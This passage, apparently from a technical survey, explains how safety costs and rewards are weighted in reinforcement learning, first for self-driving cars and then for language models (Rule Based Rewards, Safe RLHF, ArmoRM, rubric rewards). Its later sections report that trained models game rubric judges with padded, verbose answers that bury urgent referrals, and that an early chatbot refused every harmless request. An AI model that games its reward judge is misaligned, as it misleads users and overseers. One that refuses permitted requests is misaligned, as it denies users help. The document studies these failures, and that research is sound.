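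These weights fail on a full run of 1,000 steps. One collision has a cost of 63, while 64 steps on grass have a total cost of 64, so the weighted sum ranks the collision as better. If a full run can contain up to 50 potholes, the weights must rise to 1,001 for a pothole and 51,051 for a collision.

Even those weights fail when outcomes are uncertain. A 1% chance of a collision has an expected cost of about 511, so the agent would accept that risk to avoid 600 steps on grass. With larger weights, the same failure occurs at smaller probabilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that no per-step reward can rank all policies in this strict order, except in degenerate cases such as when only one objective matters.

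This also applies to the reward that Kazantzidis and colleagues learn, because the car's planner adds it up over steps. The most serious reason determines each label, but the learned reward still trades harms off against each other. People might not want a strict ranking, because it would make the car drive a whole race on grass to reduce the chance of a collision by one in a billion.

A person took about 66 minutes to make 500 comparisons when grass was the only safety reason. The resulting car spent significantly less time on grass than cars trained on plain preferences, but it took turns more slowly and earned less reward. Adding other cars and potholes as safety reasons raised the number of comparisons to 1,500. Reducing the weights for cars and potholes from 1 to 0.98 nearly eliminated driving on grass but increased contact with both obstacles.

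Lowering the weight for other cars also made the car hit potholes more often, because collisions pushed it into them, even though the weight for potholes hadn't changed. Changing the weight for one harm can therefore change how often another occurs.

Wrong answers about pairs with an unsafe clip did much more harm than wrong answers about pairs of safe clips. The car stayed off the grass when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but it no longer drove safely when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip. A second person disagreed with the first on only 6 of 293 pairs with an unsafe clip, compared with 22 of 97 pairs of safe clips.

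### The case for linear costs

A linear cost can need far fewer labels if someone supplies good features. Suppose the only feature is the number of collisions, which ranges from 0 to 1,000 per run. Ten correct yes-or-no answers about well-chosen runs are enough to find the limit, because each answer halves the range. PbCRL used 20,000 queries, but its network also had to learn what a collision looks like, so the comparison isn't fair. The difference still shows how much labelling effort can go into learning a feature that an engineer could have written down.

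A linear cost also can't level off among the worst runs. If collisions are the only feature, a run with 100 collisions always has four times the cost of a run with 25, even if no evaluator has compared the two. Designers can also set a weight by hand for a harm that rarely appears in the data. If a severe accident happens once in 10,000 runs, 18,000 pairs of randomly chosen runs would include only about four such accidents.

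An engineer can also read the weights and notice, for example, that hitting a pedestrian counts for less than hitting a bollard. If the cost is a neural network, the engineer has to think of test cases and hope they expose the mistake.

Linear costs also support guarantees about the true limit, such as that a mixture of safe drivers is itself safe. PbCRL's convergence theorem guarantees only that training reaches a locally optimal policy for the learned cost, and that cost may be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and Szepesvári saw policies swing between extremes under that condition.

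All these advantages depend on having the right features, and some harms, such as an uncomfortable manoeuvre, are hard to describe in advance. For these, a network can learn to detect each kind of harm from labels, while people choose the weights. RLSF already has this form, with one learned detector and a weight of 1. Separate detectors for hitting bollards and hitting pedestrians would let a designer weight the two differently, although any detector errors would carry over into the cost.

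## Safety rules as weighted features in training language models

A chatbot can fail by helping with something dangerous or by refusing a harmless request. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built a reward to discourage both failures. The reward combines separate detectors, each with its own weight. Each feature describes a prompt and its complete response. The reward is given once, at the end of the response, so a response's feature totals are the same as its feature values.

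Developers usually train a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Mu and colleagues found it hard to convey a detailed safety policy this way. Some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere. An early chatbot trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, because the comparisons included too few cases where people preferred another response to such a refusal.

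### From a refusal policy to features

The example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and it assigns each prompt one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. A soft refusal, used when someone asks about methods of self-harm, also declines but acknowledges the person's distress and encourages them to seek help. The third type is compliance, for instance when a user asks the chatbot to classify a hateful text.

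Mu and colleagues broke these descriptions into 21 true-or-false propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". They had observed that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. For each proposition, a language model called the grader reads the prompt, the response and a few worked examples, and outputs yes or no. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature between 0 and 1. Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

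Five more features give the probability that a response belongs to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, or containing disallowed content. Each probability is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the results. A hard refusal is ideal only if it apologizes, declines and adds nothing else. A weighted sum of the separate propositions can't express that all three conditions must hold, but a product can, as the product of "hot" and "near a person" did for the coffee robot. In total, hard refusals have 20 features, soft refusals have 23 and compliance has 18.

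### Fitting the weights

The total reward for a response c to a prompt p is

R_total(p,c) = R_general(p,c) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(p,c),

where R_general is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. The policy's rules rank the four, and each pair in which one response ranks higher adds

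max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

to the loss. A pair adds nothing once the better response leads by at least 1. The loss is convex because the total is linear in the weights, and fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per response type turned out to be enough.

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. Three propositions have invented weights of 1.5 for declining, −2 for judgmental language and −3 for disallowed content.

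| Response | Declines | Judgmental | Disallowed content | General reward | Weighted sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.8 | −0.39 | 0.41 |
| Harmful answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 2.0 | −2.86 | −0.86 |

The general reward model alone would rank the harmful answer first. With the weighted sum added, the order is right and every lead exceeds 1, so the loss is zero. If the weight on disallowed content were −1, the harmful answer would score 1.04, above the scolding refusal at 0.43. That pair would add 1.61 to the loss, and fitting would make the weight more negative.

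The size of the weights therefore depends on the general reward model as well as the policy. If the general model gave harmful answers higher scores, a larger penalty would be needed to produce the same ranking.

### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots of about GPT-4's size. One was trained only for helpfulness. Another was also trained on safety comparisons from annotators who had been labelling similar prompts for months. The third was trained with the rule-based reward and learned to imitate the ideal synthetic responses. Researchers on the team, who couldn't see which chatbot wrote each response, judged answers to 70 prompts that called for a refusal and 283 that didn't. An automated test used a larger set of internal prompts.

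| Training | Unsafe answers, human evaluation | Needless refusals, human evaluation | Unsafe answers, automated | Needless refusals, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two success rates. In the human evaluation it was 97.1 for the rule-based reward, 95.8 for helpfulness only and 91.7 for human safety data. F1 treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally bad, which is a choice of weights. A developer who cared mainly about unsafe answers would choose the chatbot trained on human safety data. The rule-based reward beats the helpfulness baseline by little more than the standard errors. The difference is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from public conversations, where Llama Guard 2, an outside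 classifier, flagged 14.3% of the helpfulness chatbot's answers and 4.8% of the rule-based chatbot's.

The automated test uses the same propositions as the training reward, so a chatbot that had learned to fool the grader would also do well on the test. The human evaluation doesn't have this weakness, but it included only 70 unsafe prompts.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content. With a smaller chatbot, these weights gave 3.8% unsafe answers and 9.7% needless refusals, compared with 5.5% and 6.3% for fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten changed the rates to 1.4% and 12.3%. (The appendix appears to swap the headings of these two columns, since only the reversed reading agrees with the text.) With the smaller hand-set weights, only 2.9% of hard refusals had the ideal style, probably because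 the general reward model outweighed them. The larger weights raised that share to 67.5%. A designer can thus change the balance by adjusting a few weights, without collecting new comparisons.

### A separate cost and prompt-dependent weights

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) keeps safety separate from the reward, whereas Mu and colleagues add it to the reward. Annotators ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed a risk in none of 14 categories. One neural network learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings, and another learned a cost from the harm rankings and safety labels, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Separate questions also made annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7%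 when they gave one overall preference.

Training maximizes average reward subject to a limit on average cost, and a Lagrange multiplier rises when the chatbot's average cost exceeds the limit. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe, but that condition is hard to train for, so they limited the average cost instead.

"Safe RLHF" compared a multiplier on the cost that changes during training with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved the chatbot less than the changing multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. The seven weights were widely spaced, so a fixed weight between them might still work well. Over three rounds of training, harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The later rounds also added prompts from researchers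 who had attacked the chatbot, so the drop wasn't due to the multiplier alone.

Later work changed the constraint or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a successor that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

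*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that uses a weighted sum whose weights vary with the prompt. A language model with a linear output layer scores each response on 19 named attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network takes only the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Safety can therefore count heavily for a question about weapons and hardly at all for one about algebra.

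ArmoRM ranks responses to a prompt by a weighted sum of attributes, but the weights vary from prompt to prompt, so an auditor has to check them on many prompts. A dangerous request that looks like an algebra problem could get a low weight on safety.

On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size. Their safety scores were 92.2 and 87.8. ArmoRM's training also included detailed ratings that the ordinary model's training did not, so the comparison doesn't show how much the varying weights contributed.

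### Rubrics with a new feature list for every prompt

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends the weighted sum to open-ended questions in general. Each prompt comes with its own rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights, and a language model judges whether the response meets each one. The reward is the weighted sum of these judgments, rescaled so that rewards from long and short rubrics are comparable. In another version, the model reads the whole rubric and gives a single score.

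By 2026, researchers had evidence that training on such rewards can raise the score while making the answers worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. In medicine, even when the judge used in training was accurate, three stronger language models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

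One likely reason is that most of the weight rewards including something. In 500 rubrics, criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out held 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational.

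*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding the features together. In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much reward as correctly sending a patient to hospital, and it is far easier to produce. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

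A trained model learned to exploit this. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians wrote for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

### Fixed weights against other ways of combining scores

The same experiments kept the wording of the criteria the same and changed only how the reward combined them. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria not used in training.

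| Reward for a model with 4 billion parameters | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single overall score recovered slightly more. Different weights and shorter answers didn't help. A group is worth its full weight only if all its criteria hold, like a feature formed by multiplying the criteria together, so extra advice can't make up for a missing referral in the same group. The proposed method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric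 scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage.

ProRubric recovers less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so gaps in the criteria may well matter too, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. It still adds up the scores of its two to five groups, so one group can offset another to some extent. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Language models did all the scoring, and nobody tested the answers on patients.

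Giving the criteria different weights failed in this test, but other weights might still work. If a critical criterion's weight exceeds the sum of the others, meeting the others can't make up for missing it, just as the penalty for a collision had to exceed the total penalty for every possible step on grass. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies this reasoning in one of its prompts to criteria about what to leave out. The judge must set their weights so that breaking one lowers the score by at least as much as adding more content could raise it.

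Other researchers change the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that this consistently beat fixed weights across several algorithms, datasets and model families. The gains were small where the aims conflicted, as when shorter answers were also less accurate. *SAW* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that still vary widely within the current batch of responses. Applied strictly, this rule would give a safety reward no weight if every response in the batch earned it equally, until failures appeared again.

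*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric as written but scores answers on a random selection of its criteria each time. Scores on unfamiliar kinds of questions had risen and then fallen during training, and the random selection is meant to stop the model from tailoring its answers to a fixed list.

### Whether the features measure what their names say

The value of a proposition such as "contains disallowed content" is one language model's estimate about another's text, not a direct measurement like a speedometer reading. If the harmful answer in the invented example disguises its content so well that the grader's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the answer's total rises to 1.84, level with the ideal refusal, even though the weights have not changed.

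Mu and colleagues checked their graders against the 518 hand-labelled responses. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 96.9% on disallowed content and 82.9% on whether a response fully complied. The smallest grader averaged 43.8%. A medium-sized grader was right 10.1% of the time about whether a refusal contained additional content, yet the reward built on it ranked a flawed response above an ideal hard refusal in only 0.6% of comparisons.

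Fitted weights can hide such errors. If a grader usually gives the wrong answer, a weight of the opposite sign makes its output useful, and other features can also compensate for it. The ranking is then correct, but someone reading the weights would misunderstand what the reward encourages. The test responses also came from the same synthetic process as the fitting data, so they don't include new kinds of response that a chatbot might start producing during training.

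Training favors responses that the judge wrongly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so the reward didn't show when to stop training.

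In 36% of the wrongly credited criteria, the response met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a version of this error that matters for safety, called "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing.

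An attribute can also measure something real other than the quality it is named for. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so a high helpfulness score partly reflected length. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. The correlation may not stay at zero for the responses a chatbot produces after training. *reward-lens* (2026) found that ArmoRM's preferences form at widely varying depths in the network. This is consistent with weights that depend on the prompt, but it doesn't test whether the attributes match their names.

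Even a judge that is always right can distort the weights. Suppose it scores one criterion 0.9 when it is met and 0.1 when it isn't, but scores another 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, meeting the first criterion adds 0.8 to the reward and meeting the second adds only 0.2. This is the problem of units again, because the judge's confidence sets the scale of each feature. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies this effect. GDPO, one of the methods listed in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), puts separate rewards on a common scale before adding them.

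The choice of judge also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than the best individual judge. Giving more weight to confident judges, and ignoring responses on which the judges disagreed strongly, did better than any individual judge on a medical and a scientific benchmark. This method can't catch mistakes that all the judges share. Such mistakes are plausible, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same.
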